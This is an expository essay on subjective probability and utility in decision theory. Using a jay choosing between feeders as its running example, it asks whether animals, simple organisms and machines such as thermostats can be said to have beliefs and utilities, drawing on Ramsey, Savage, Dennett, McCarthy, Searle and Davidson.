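# Subjective Probability and Utility in Animals, Simple Organisms and Artificial Agents

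## What are subjective probability and utility, and how are they read off choices?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend on what it believes and what it wants. In its standard form, it describes an agent by two sets of numbers, subjective probabilities and utilities. A subjective probability is the agent's degree of belief that something is the case, from 0 to 1, and it may differ from the true frequency. A utility is a number for how strongly the agent favours an outcome. In 1926, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey sketched how to work out both from an agent's choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (in 1944) and the statistician Leonard Savage (in 1954) then gave the theory the form most economists and philosophers know.

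They had people in mind, but their conditions concern choices, and birds, nematode worms, slime moulds, chess programs and language models also do one thing when they could have done another. Whether any of these has probabilities and utilities depends first on what the numbers are supposed to represent. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, remarked that "even animals might be said continually to make such decisions", although he presumed that formal reasoning played no part in them. He also noted that economists apply the theory of a single person to families, corporations and nations.

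### A jay and two feeders

Suppose a jay has two feeders in its range. The feeder at the edge of the wood always holds sunflower seeds. The garden feeder holds peanuts if the householder filled it that morning, and is empty otherwise. The jay cannot see from its perch whether the garden feeder has peanuts.

In Savage's vocabulary, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice. Here there are two states, garden feeder full and garden feeder empty. An event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage wrote "consequence") is anything that may happen to the agent, such as getting a peanut. An act is a rule that attaches one outcome to each state. The jay has three acts worth listing, with a utility in brackets after each outcome:

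| Act | Garden feeder full | Garden feeder empty |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the garden | peanut (10) | nothing (0) |
| Fly to the wood | seed (4) | seed (4) |
| Look first | peanut, a little late (9) | seed, a little late (3) |

The plan "look first" is to fly over the garden, land if the feeder is full, and carry on to the wood if it is empty. Savage counted a plan as a single act because, like any other act, it assigns an outcome to every state.

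The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that brings it about. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes it as

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

where S₁ to Sₘ are the states and O₁ to Oₘ are the outcomes of act A in those states. An expected utility maximizer picks an act for which this sum is highest. If the jay's probability for "full" is 0.5, the garden scores 5, the wood 4 and looking first 6, so it should look. At 0.95 the garden wins with 9.5 against 8.7 for looking. At 0.1 the wood wins. The bird's tastes are the same in all three cases and only its belief has moved.

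The table is a drastic simplification. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that an outcome's description should include any circumstance that would make the agent like the outcome more or less. A peanut with a hawk overhead is therefore a different outcome from a peanut with no hawk nearby. Applied fully, the rule produces what Savage called a grand world, which includes every eventuality. Real applications use small worlds, and Savage admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing one. Experimenters can at least ask a human decision-maker whether the table has left something out. They cannot ask a jay, so they have to hope that the bird makes no distinctions missing from the table.

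### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose an observer knows only that the jay chooses peanuts over seeds and seeds over nothing. Utilities of 10, 4 and 0 fit those choices, but so do 10, 9 and 0. If the garden feeder is equally likely to be full of peanuts or empty, flying there has an expected utility of 5 under both assignments. That is more than the utility of a seed under the first assignment and less under the second, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the jay does better to fly to the feeder or take a seed.

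Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that utility numbers represent only the order of an agent's preferences. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture chapter *Preference* calls this the ordinalist challenge and sets out von Neumann's reply, which uses choices among gambles to measure utility. For example, an experimenter could offer a jay a choice between a seed and a machine that releases a peanut with a known probability and otherwise nothing. The experimenter would then adjust the probability until the jay was indifferent between the two. If that happened at 0.4, the seed's utility would be 4 on a scale where nothing is 0 and a peanut is 10.

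### The axioms, and choices that would break them

The measurement works only if the agent's preferences meet certain coherence conditions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern listed. The versions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), but use feeders as examples instead of holidays and dollars. A "lottery" is any option that yields its prizes with fixed chances.

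*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Imagine a jay that hesitates between a peanut and a bath, and still hesitates after someone adds a crumb to the peanut. If it had been indifferent, the crumb should have made it prefer the peanut. This jay has no ranking of the two, so completeness fails. For theorists who take preference to be just choice, completeness holds almost automatically, because the bird has to do something. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and for them completeness is a substantive assumption.

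*Transitivity* means that an agent which prefers a peanut to a seed, and a seed to a berry, also prefers a peanut to a berry. A jay that has the first two preferences but takes the berry over the peanut violates transitivity. The usual objection to such preferences is that a trader could use them to gradually take what the agent has. Holding a peanut, the jay would trade the peanut and a crumb for the berry, then the berry for a seed, then the seed for the original peanut, and so lose the crumb.

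*Continuity* requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, there is some lottery between the worst and the best that the agent finds exactly as good as the middle one. A jay violates this if it prefers a peanut to a seed but would take the seed over any gamble between a peanut and death by hawk, however small the chance of death. Many people say they would likewise refuse any risk to their lives for ten dollars. But according to the encyclopedia, these people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. The jay, too, accepts some risk from hawks each time it comes down to feed.

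*Independence* is the condition that does most to produce the expected utility formula. If two lotteries share a part, with the same chance of the same prize, that part should make no difference to which of them the agent prefers. Suppose four feeders each draw one ticket from a hundred and pay out in peanuts, some large and some slightly smaller:

| Feeder | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
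|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | large | small |
| 2 | small | small | small |
| 3 | nothing | large | nothing |
| 4 | small | small | nothing |

Feeders 1 and 2 give the same reward on tickets 35 to 100, and so do feeders 3 and 4. Without the last column, the two pairs are identical. A jay that picks feeder 2 over feeder 1 but feeder 3 over feeder 4 therefore breaks independence. No utilities can fit these choices, because with the utility of nothing set at 0, choosing feeder 2 requires 0.34·u(small) to exceed 0.33·u(large), and choosing feeder 3 requires the reverse. The economist Maurice Allais devised the original version of this problem in 1953, with money as the prize, and many people choose in the same inconsistent way.

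The agent must also be indifferent between a lottery whose prize is a ticket in another lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. A jay would violate this condition if it avoided a feeder merely because the feeder spun two wheels instead of one.

Savage distinguished two uses for axioms of this kind. He used them mainly to check his own decisions. When he noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, he felt uncomfortable and found it easy to reverse one of them. But he allowed that the axioms could also serve as predictions about how "people, or animals" behave, a "crude and shallow empirical theory" with a limited range. A jay cannot review and correct its preferences, so the predictive use is the relevant one for animals, and a violation then counts as evidence against the theory.

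### From stated chances to the agent's own probabilities

Von Neumann's method assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. If a machine has a 0.4 chance of giving a peanut, the agent must believe that the chance is 0.4. A person can read the odds on a card, but a jay has to learn them from experience and may get them wrong. Other events, such as a householder filling the feeder this morning, have no stated odds.

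Savage started without stated chances, deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. His best-known condition is the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so buys without waiting for the result. The formal version resembles independence. Suppose two feeders both offer a seed in wet weather, but in dry weather one offers a peanut and the other a grub, and the jay prefers the peanut feeder. If both feeders are changed to offer nothing in wet weather, their wet-weather outcomes still match, so the jay should still prefer the peanut feeder, and switching to the grub feeder would violate the principle.

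The principle is reasonable only if the choice of act does not change the chances of the states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. If the householder brings out peanuts after seeing a jay land, "full" and "empty" are poor states for the table, because the jay's landing helps determine which one holds.

Belief enters through a comparison of bets. Savage's illustration is a man with a brown egg and a white egg in his hand. Offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good, and promise to replace both eggs with sound ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, then the brown egg is more probably good *to him*. For the jay, put the same peanut behind either of two doors and see which door it tries. This gives a ranking of events by probability, provided some further conditions hold:

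- The ranking must not depend on the size of the prize. A jay that tries the left door for a peanut and the right door for a crumb breaks this condition.
- The agent's ranking of outcomes must not shift with the state in which it receives them (a jay that cares for peanuts only in cold weather is a problem for the measurement of belief).
- The agent must prefer something to something else. From a bird indifferent to everything one learns nothing.
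- It must be possible to divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, for instance by adding a long run of coin tosses to the description of each state. This turns a ranking of events into numbers.

### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, then every event can be assigned a probability and every outcome a utility such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a similar result for lotteries with known chances, so their theorem yields only utilities. Neither proof depends on how the agent arrives at its choices.

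Both theorems also determine how far the numbers can vary. In Savage's theorem, only one assignment of probabilities fits the agent's preferences. Utilities are fixed up to the choice of zero and unit, so if u fits the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. *Preference* compares this with temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Likewise, doubling the jay's utilities of 10, 4 and 0 and adding one gives 21, 9 and 1, so it is meaningless to call a peanut two and a half times as good as a seed. The ratio of the gaps is the same on every scale, so the step from nothing to a seed is always four tenths of the step from nothing to a peanut. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between agents. Two jays with identical preferences, including preferences over gambles, might differ enormously in how much the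 outcomes matter to them.

### Ramsey's measurement, step by step

Finding out what one bird believes requires a procedure, which a theorem about all possible preferences does not itself provide. Ramsey described such a procedure almost thirty years before Savage's book. It starts without any known chances or utilities and has three steps.

The first is to find an event that the agent treats as even odds. Put a lamp beside two perches and let it flash red or green after the jay has landed. The left perch delivers a peanut if the lamp shows red and nothing if green. The right perch delivers nothing if red and a peanut if green. The jay likes peanuts better than nothing, and suppose it is indifferent between the perches. Write q for its probability of red, A for the peanut and C for nothing. Then

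q·u(A) + (1 − q)·u(C) = q·u(C) + (1 − q)·u(A),

which rearranges to (2q − 1)·(u(A) − u(C)) = 0. The utilities differ, so q must be one half. The utilities themselves drop out, which is why the step can come first. It does need the jay not to care about the colour of the lamp for its own sake. Philosophers call such an event ethically neutral. If red light frightens the bird, a peanut under a red lamp is not the same outcome as a peanut under a green one, and the equation is wrong.

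Next, we use the lamp to scale the utilities. We set u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 10, which is only a choice of zero and unit. We then look for four foods, ranked between nothing and a peanut, such that the jay finds each one as good as an even-odds gamble between the outcomes ranked just above and below it. The utility of each food is then midway between those of its neighbours, so the six outcomes have utilities 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If a sunflower seed, B, is the second food up from nothing, u(B) = 4.

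Now for the probability. Return to the garden feeder and offer the jay a choice between a seed for sure and "a peanut if the householder has filled the feeder, otherwise nothing". Suppose it is indifferent. With p for its probability that the feeder is full,

4 = p·10 + (1 − p)·0, so p = 0.4.

In general, p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)). This is a ratio of utility differences, so it does not depend on the scale. Replacing the utilities 10, 4 and 0 with 21, 9 and 1 gives 8/20, which is again 0.4. This is the jay's subjective probability, and it may differ from the true frequency with which the householder fills the feeder, which may be 0.9.

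This can look circular, since it assumes the expected utility formula to find the numbers that go into it. *Preference* answers that every measurement of something unobservable relies on an assumed link to something observable, as a thermometer relies on the expansion of mercury. An animal's choices can also show that the assumption is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition presupposes that the probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1. We can test this by reversing the bet and offering the jay "nothing if the feeder is full, a peanut if it is empty". At p = 0.4 this is worth 6, so the jay should find it exactly as good as the third food on the ladder. If the jay instead treats it as worth 5, its probabilities for full and empty are 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 0.9, so no single probability fits both choices.

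### What the procedure takes for granted

None of the steps above requires language or a human chooser. Savage objected to settling preferences by introspection, and he doubted that people's answers to questions about probability had much to do with their behaviour under uncertainty, apart from their verbal behaviour. He thought that offering real choices was in principle the better method, and that asking people what they would do was an easier substitute. Researchers can offer a jay real choices even though they can't ask it what it would do.

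The method is still demanding, because a single choice can't show whether an agent is indifferent. A bird that lands on the left perch may prefer it or may have had to land somewhere. Savage's remedy is to add a tiny bonus to one option and see whether the choice tips, but this assumes that the tester already knows what the agent counts as a bonus. Acting on one choice can also change the next. In Savage's example, a hot man would like a swim, a shower and a beer, in that order. Once he has taken the swim, his choice between the shower and the beer is no longer the one he would have made while hot. People can avoid this problem by ranking all three in advance, knowing that two will be drawn at random and that they will receive whichever of those they ranked higher. A jay can't give such a ranking, so the experimenter has to repeat the choice on another day, when the bird may be less hungry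 or may have learned something about the householder.

The largest demand of Savage's theorem is that the agent have preferences over every act, meaning every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. Two states and three outcomes give nine acts and therefore 36 pairs to compare, which an experimenter could manage. Ten states and three outcomes give 59,049 acts and about 1.7 billion pairs. Even ten states are too few, because the condition about ever less probable events requires infinitely many.

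Many of the acts are also impossible. Joyce's rule for describing outcomes requires outcomes such as "a peanut with a hawk overhead". There must then be an act that yields this outcome in the state where no hawk is about, and no experimenter can build a feeder that does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a tension inside Savage's theory, because describing outcomes more finely makes his axioms more plausible but the acts more absurd.

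The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids these problems. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent needs preferences only among propositions that it considers possible. The theory weights each way an act might turn out by the probability of that result *given the act*, so it can handle a householder who responds to landing jays. But the mathematician Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for this theory does not in general yield a unique probability. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree even about which of two events is more likely. Joyce thinks this is as it should be, and that preferences alone yield a unique probability only under conditions that are too strong.

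With a wild jay, the shortage of choices becomes a problem well before any of this. Suppose a full garden feeder is worth 10 to the bird and an empty one 0. The jay goes to the garden when the wood offers a seed worth 4, and to the wood on the one morning when it offers a food worth 6. If its belief about the garden was the same on both mornings, its probability that the feeder is full lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Even that range depends on utilities that somebody had to measure first, using an apparatus of lamps and perches that jays don't encounter in a wood.

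## What is claimed when a worm or a machine is said to have beliefs and utilities?

Suppose an experimenter applies Ramsey's full procedure to a jay and finds a probability of 0.4 that the garden feeder is full. People who report this number can mean different things by it. The weakest claim, the *as-if claim*, is that the jay chooses as an expected utility maximizer with that probability would, whatever goes on in its head. The *interpretationist claim* is that the jay really has the belief, because having a belief consists in behaving in ways that the belief helps to predict. The *realist claim* adds that some state of the jay's brain plays the role of the belief, another plays the role of the desire for peanuts, and together they cause the jay to fly where it does.

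All three claims can be made about a thermostat, a nematode worm or a person. Disputes about whether a machine "really" has beliefs often remain unresolved because one side asserts the as-if claim while the other denies the realist one.

### Leaves that seek the sun

The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known illustration of the as-if claim in 1953. He proposed that leaves grow around a tree as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as its neighbours left available, knew the relevant physics, and could move instantly to any free position. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, and that the difference will shrink or vanish if something shades the south side. Friedman did not count it against the hypothesis that leaves neither deliberate nor know physics, because the hypothesis concerns only where the leaves are dense.

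He did think another hypothesis was better, that sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun. He preferred it because it belongs to a general theory that explains many other things, not because its assumptions are more realistic. But he was mainly concerned with firms, and argued that they behave as if they calculated the most profitable output, because those that stray too far from it lose money and close.

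An as-if claim holds only under certain conditions, and Friedman considered a statement of those conditions part of the hypothesis. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost as it would in a vacuum, but a feather does not. Similarly, the leaf hypothesis would fail if someone shaded the south side of a tree for an afternoon. Leaves that could move at once would crowd onto the north side, but real leaves stay where they grew.

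In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call a system an as-if agent, relative to a theory of rational choice and a particular set of beliefs and goals, if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory prescribes for those beliefs and goals. A thermostat qualifies if it switches the heating like an agent that wants the room at 20 degrees and trusts its sensor. A worm qualifies if some probabilities and utilities fit its choices between patches of bacteria, and a person qualifies if some fit her bets and purchases. McGregor and colleagues also prove that every system can be described in terms of beliefs and a goal, if only trivially, so an as-if claim is not very informative unless we specify the beliefs and goals in advance.

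### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the interpretationist claim by comparing three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Under the physical stance, we could predict when an alarm clock will ring by calculating the motions of its parts from the laws of physics. Under the design stance, which is easier, we assume that the clock will do what its maker designed it to do. Under the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

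Dennett's starting rule is to credit the agent with believing every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A jay that watched the householder fill the feeder this morning believes that the feeder is full, but has no belief about the brand of peanuts. The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. It works on other mammals well enough to help people design traps, and even on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. Dennett also applies it to chess computers, thermostats and apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come.

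His argument from the success of the stance to the truth of the attribution has four premises:

1. The intentional stance reliably predicts the behaviour of some systems.
2. It succeeds because their behaviour has a pattern that a purely physical description misses.
3. The pattern is objective, and exists whether or not anyone looks for it.
4. To have beliefs and desires is simply to behave in a way that the stance reliably predicts.

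It follows that a system which the stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.

The first premise has wide support, even among philosophers who think that neuroscience will one day make talk of belief obsolete. To support the second, Dennett adapts an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick and imagines Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But countless other finger movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed that all those movements are ways of ordering the shares.

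Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended the third premise with a test for whether a pattern is real. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, then ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, even with a short list of misprinted dots added. If there are so many misprints that the description and its list are no shorter than the full listing, that description no longer captures a pattern.

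He applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a vast arrangement of these cells could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realized it was playing chess could instead look for White's best move, which would usually take only moments but might occasionally give the wrong prediction.

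Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. A critic can grant that the pattern is real and useful but still say that beliefs are something else, which sometimes produces the pattern. Dennett replies, in part, that there is no principled line between systems that have beliefs and systems that we merely treat as if they did. He does exclude some things, such as a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we could already predict that without mentioning beliefs or desires.

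The same reasoning counts against saying that a thermostat has beliefs, since an engineer can predict what it does without mentioning them. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and only these, but "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. People pass this test easily, while a simple thermostat fails because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. A worm would pass if it reached food by several routes, using different senses and movements, but not if one reflex accounted for them all.

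The interpretationist claim also implies that an animal may have no single correct probability to measure. In *Real Patterns*, two observers, Brown and Jones, have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They sometimes predict different things, but over the years both do equally well, and each treats the failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there need be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. Likewise, suppose that a probability of 0.4 with one set of utilities and a probability of 0.5 with another predict a jay's choices equally well, but fail on different days. For Dennett there may then be no fact about which probability is the bird's own. This indeterminacy goes beyond the choice of zero and unit for utility, which never changes a prediction. A realist would say that one of the two probabilities may still be correct, even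 if no experiment on the bird's choices could show which.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that attributing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when the attribution expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

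His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. The attribution meets his conditions because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. He also preferred to attribute the fewest beliefs that would account for the behaviour, so he attributed none to a stone.

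McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he pointed out that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms. He also found the vocabulary useful for diagnosing faults. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

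These are all-or-nothing beliefs, and attributing them to a thermostat falls well short of attributing subjective probabilities to it. Ramsey's method requires an agent that can choose between gambles, which a thermostat cannot do. Any probability above one half that the room is too cold would explain why it turns on the heat, provided that wrongly heating the room is as bad as wrongly leaving it cold. If one mistake is worse than the other, the threshold is no longer one half. The thermostat's behaviour therefore supports "it believes the room is too cold" much better than it supports any particular probability.

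### What the states mean, and to whom

The realist claim requires more than a pattern in behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in behaviour also appears in the structures of the brain, a position Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". Dennett shows why the pattern in behaviour doesn't guarantee a matching one in the brain, using two programs that produce similar pictures of striped dots. One prints clean stripes and then adds random errors. The other starts with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpens the contrast until edges appear. Only the first program contains a rule for printing stripes. Similarly, an animal might behave as if it had definite beliefs without having a separate brain state for each one.

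To establish the realist claim for a worm, a biologist would need to find activity in its nervous system that tracked, say, the presence of food, and other activity that tracked its need for food. Altering either activity should change the worm's movements in the way a change in belief or desire would. This is at least conceivable in the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. The same standard applies to people, but no one can yet identify the brain state that is someone's belief that there is milk in the fridge.

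In many thermostats, a metal strip bends with the temperature, a dial sets the temperature the householder wants, and together they determine whether the switch closes. If having states with the right causal roles were enough for belief and desire, the bend of the strip would be the thermostat's belief and the dial setting would be its desire. Critics who reject this conclusion therefore argue that the states must also mean something to the device itself.

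The philosopher John Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the three, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). Searle admired McCarthy's courage but thought the answer absurd. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that the thoughts of people and animals can be about things because of causal features of the brain, and that running a program never produces this capacity by itself. For Searle, "too cold" is the householder's interpretation of a bent strip. McCarthy conceded part of this, writing that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

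Dennett agrees that the thermostat's connection to temperature is weak. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But he thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree. If we give the device an eye that recognizes shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition makes it harder to connect the mechanism to anything other than room heating, and more natural to say that its states are about heat and about the particular room it heats. Searle's view has no such scale, and because it does not specify which causal features of a brain matter, an experimenter has little to test in a worm.

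The philosopher Fred Dretske turned the complaint about meaning into a more testable condition, that what an internal state means must help to explain what the system does. The thermostat fails this condition. The bend in its metal strip carries information about the temperature, but the strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew this and wired it accordingly. An animal that learns can meet the condition, because an internal state can gain control of its behaviour because of what that state indicated in the animal's own past.

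Under this condition, whether a worm has a belief depends partly on its history. A nematode that has avoided a smell since hatching has no belief about it, whereas one that learned to avoid the smell after eating harmful bacteria might. If the two now behave alike in every possible test, an interpretationist has to attribute the same beliefs to both, but Dretske does not have to.

### Ramsey's chicken

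Ramsey had considered a learned avoidance of this sort in 1927. He wrote that we can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it leaves such caterpillars alone because of unpleasant experiences with them. He suggested that this behaviour amounts to a belief about poison because it is useful only if the caterpillars are poisonous, since avoiding harmless ones means missing food. More generally, a set of actions that is useful if and only if p is true could count as the belief that p, and the belief would be true whenever the actions were useful. Ramsey then set the chicken aside and turned to beliefs that people express in words.

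The idea later became known as "success semantics". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, the philosopher José Bermúdez uses it to work out what animals believe, taking true beliefs to be those that lead an animal to act in ways that satisfy its desires. Another philosopher, Donald Davidson, denied that a creature without language could have any beliefs.

Ramsey's account of the chicken leaves out degrees of belief, which he had described how to measure only a year earlier. Suppose a harmless caterpillar is worth 10 to the chicken, going without is worth 0, and a poisonous one is worth −40. If p is the chicken's probability that the caterpillar is poisonous, eating it has an expected utility of

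10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p,

which is negative whenever p is above 0.2. A chicken with a probability of 0.25 should therefore refuse the caterpillar, even though it takes the caterpillar to be probably harmless. Refusing shows only that the risk is too high for this chicken, given how much it dislikes being ill.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Dennett's method starts by assuming that the agent is rational, and as-if claims compare a system with a theory of rational choice. But researchers in different fields mean different things by "rational". The behavioural ecologist Kacelnik (2004) distinguished three meanings in *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology*. *Psychological rationality*, the notion used by philosophers and psychologists, means adopting beliefs for appropriate reasons. *Economic rationality* means choosing consistently, so that the choices maximize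 some utility. *Biological rationality* means behaving in ways that promote the animal's fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes.

Behaviour can promote fitness without any reasoning. *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?*, a seminar handout that draws on Kacelnik's work, gives the example of an eye-blink, which protects the eye whether or not the animal acts for reasons. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee fitness, since someone may examine the evidence carefully, form well-founded beliefs and decide to remain childless.

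Good reasoning and consistent choice also do not always occur together. A thermostat responds the same way every time but has no reasons for what it does. A person may have excellent evidence for all her beliefs about three desserts and still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Savage's own preferences were sometimes circular in this way.

Consistency and fitness can also diverge. A jay that always preferred nothing to a seed, and a seed to a peanut, could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and starve. Conversely, *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) cites work by Kacelnik and his colleagues on animals that sometimes choose an option yielding less food in the short term, to check whether conditions have changed. This is sensible in a changing world, but it can make their preferences look intransitive.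 Joyce's rule for describing outcomes matters again here. If an experimenter records only the food, a bird that tries the poorer feeder looks inconsistent. If the outcome is "less food, but news about the feeder", the same choice may be consistent.

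## Does having beliefs require language?

Ramsey was willing to say that a chicken believes a caterpillar to be poisonous. Davidson (1975) argued in *Thought and Talk* that no creature has beliefs unless it can interpret the speech of others, and he returned to the argument in *Rational Animals*. René Descartes had reached a similar conclusion three centuries earlier. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes thought that animals never speak because they have no thoughts to express. He pointed out that magpies and parrots have suitable vocal organs but never use them to declare a thought. Descartes treated the absence of speech as evidence that animals lack thought, whereas Davidson held that a creature without language could not have beliefs, however cleverly it behaved.

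He did not dispute the as-if claim, and he granted that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires works for dogs and frogs much as it does for people, and that we have no practical alternative. But if he is right, a jay's probability of 0.4 that the feeder is full only summarizes its choices, and the jay has no beliefs about the feeder.

His case, put together from both essays, runs as follows:

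1. A belief has its content only because of its place in a large network of other beliefs, many of them true.
2. Desires, intentions, hopes and fears get their content from the same network, so a creature without beliefs has none of these either.
3. A creature with such a network can be surprised, and to be surprised is to realize that something one believed was false. Having beliefs therefore requires having the concept of belief.
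4. The concept of belief includes the contrast between what someone believes and what is true, and a creature can acquire this contrast only by communicating in a language.
5. Therefore a creature without language has no beliefs and no desires.

Davidson claimed that a thinker must have a language, not that every thought needs a sentence to express it. He called his case for this an "argument", in quotation marks, and admitted that critics could challenge it at several points.

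### Barking up the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm held that we would be right to say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak.

Davidson asked whether a dog said to believe that the cat is in the oak also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in view, which is the same tree. In a person these are two beliefs, because someone who knows nothing about the trees' ages can have the first without the second. Davidson could not see how to make sense of the question for a dog, so he doubted that the original report of its belief was as clear as it looked.

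A decision theorist faces the same difficulty when writing down the dog's states and outcomes. Here is a first attempt, with utilities in brackets:

| Act | Cat in the oak | Cat in the maple |
|---|---|---|
| Bark at the oak | cat (10) | no cat (0) |
| Bark at the maple | no cat (0) | cat (10) |

If the dog maximizes expected utility and barks at the oak, its probability for the first column is at least one half. Now rename that column "cat in the older tree". Nothing changes, because the oak is the older tree in both of the states listed. The two descriptions come apart only if the theorist adds states in which the maple is older. Suppose a woman watching from the window gives a probability of 0.8 to the cat's being in the oak and, independently, 0.9 to the oak's being older. Her probability that the cat is in the older tree is then

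0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

We can check this figure by offering her a bet on the older tree. We can't offer the dog such a bet if the ages of trees make no difference to anything it does. States that mention tree ages would therefore draw distinctions that the dog's choices could not reveal, so the theorist should leave them out.

This answer works best if the content of a belief is not a sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think*, a doctoral dissertation, examines theories that treat the content as a set of possible worlds or a type of situation, and finds animal belief far more plausible on these theories than on those that give content a linguistic structure. Savage's events are contents of this nonlinguistic kind, since each is a set of states that stays the same whatever words we use to pick it out. "Oak" is then the theorist's label for something the dog distinguishes in its own way.

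Some differences in description show up in behaviour. Suppose the cat always climbs the same potted tree, and an experimenter moves the pot between chases. The theorist should list places as states if the dog runs to the old spot, and trees if it runs to the pot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this general reply to Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez, among others. They hold that scientists can choose between descriptions by studying what an animal can tell apart, and can stipulate that "tree", in a report of a dog's belief, means only what the dog's behaviour warrants.

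Outcomes are harder to specify. The table lists only "cat" and "no cat", but perhaps the dog also enjoys barking at trees. Suppose after ten quiet minutes, when the cat may have left both trees, the dog is indifferent between staying at the oak and leaving for a biscuit worth 4. With the utilities in the table, its probability that the cat is in the oak is 0.4. If barking at an empty tree is worth 2 to the dog instead of 0, then 4 = 10p + 2(1 − p), and p is 0.25. So if we overlook the dog's enjoyment of barking, we will also be wrong about how strongly it believes the cat is in the oak.

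None of this is unique to dogs, although we can at least ask people what they believe and desire. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the claim that someone who knew every physical fact could work out from those facts alone what any given agent believes and desires.

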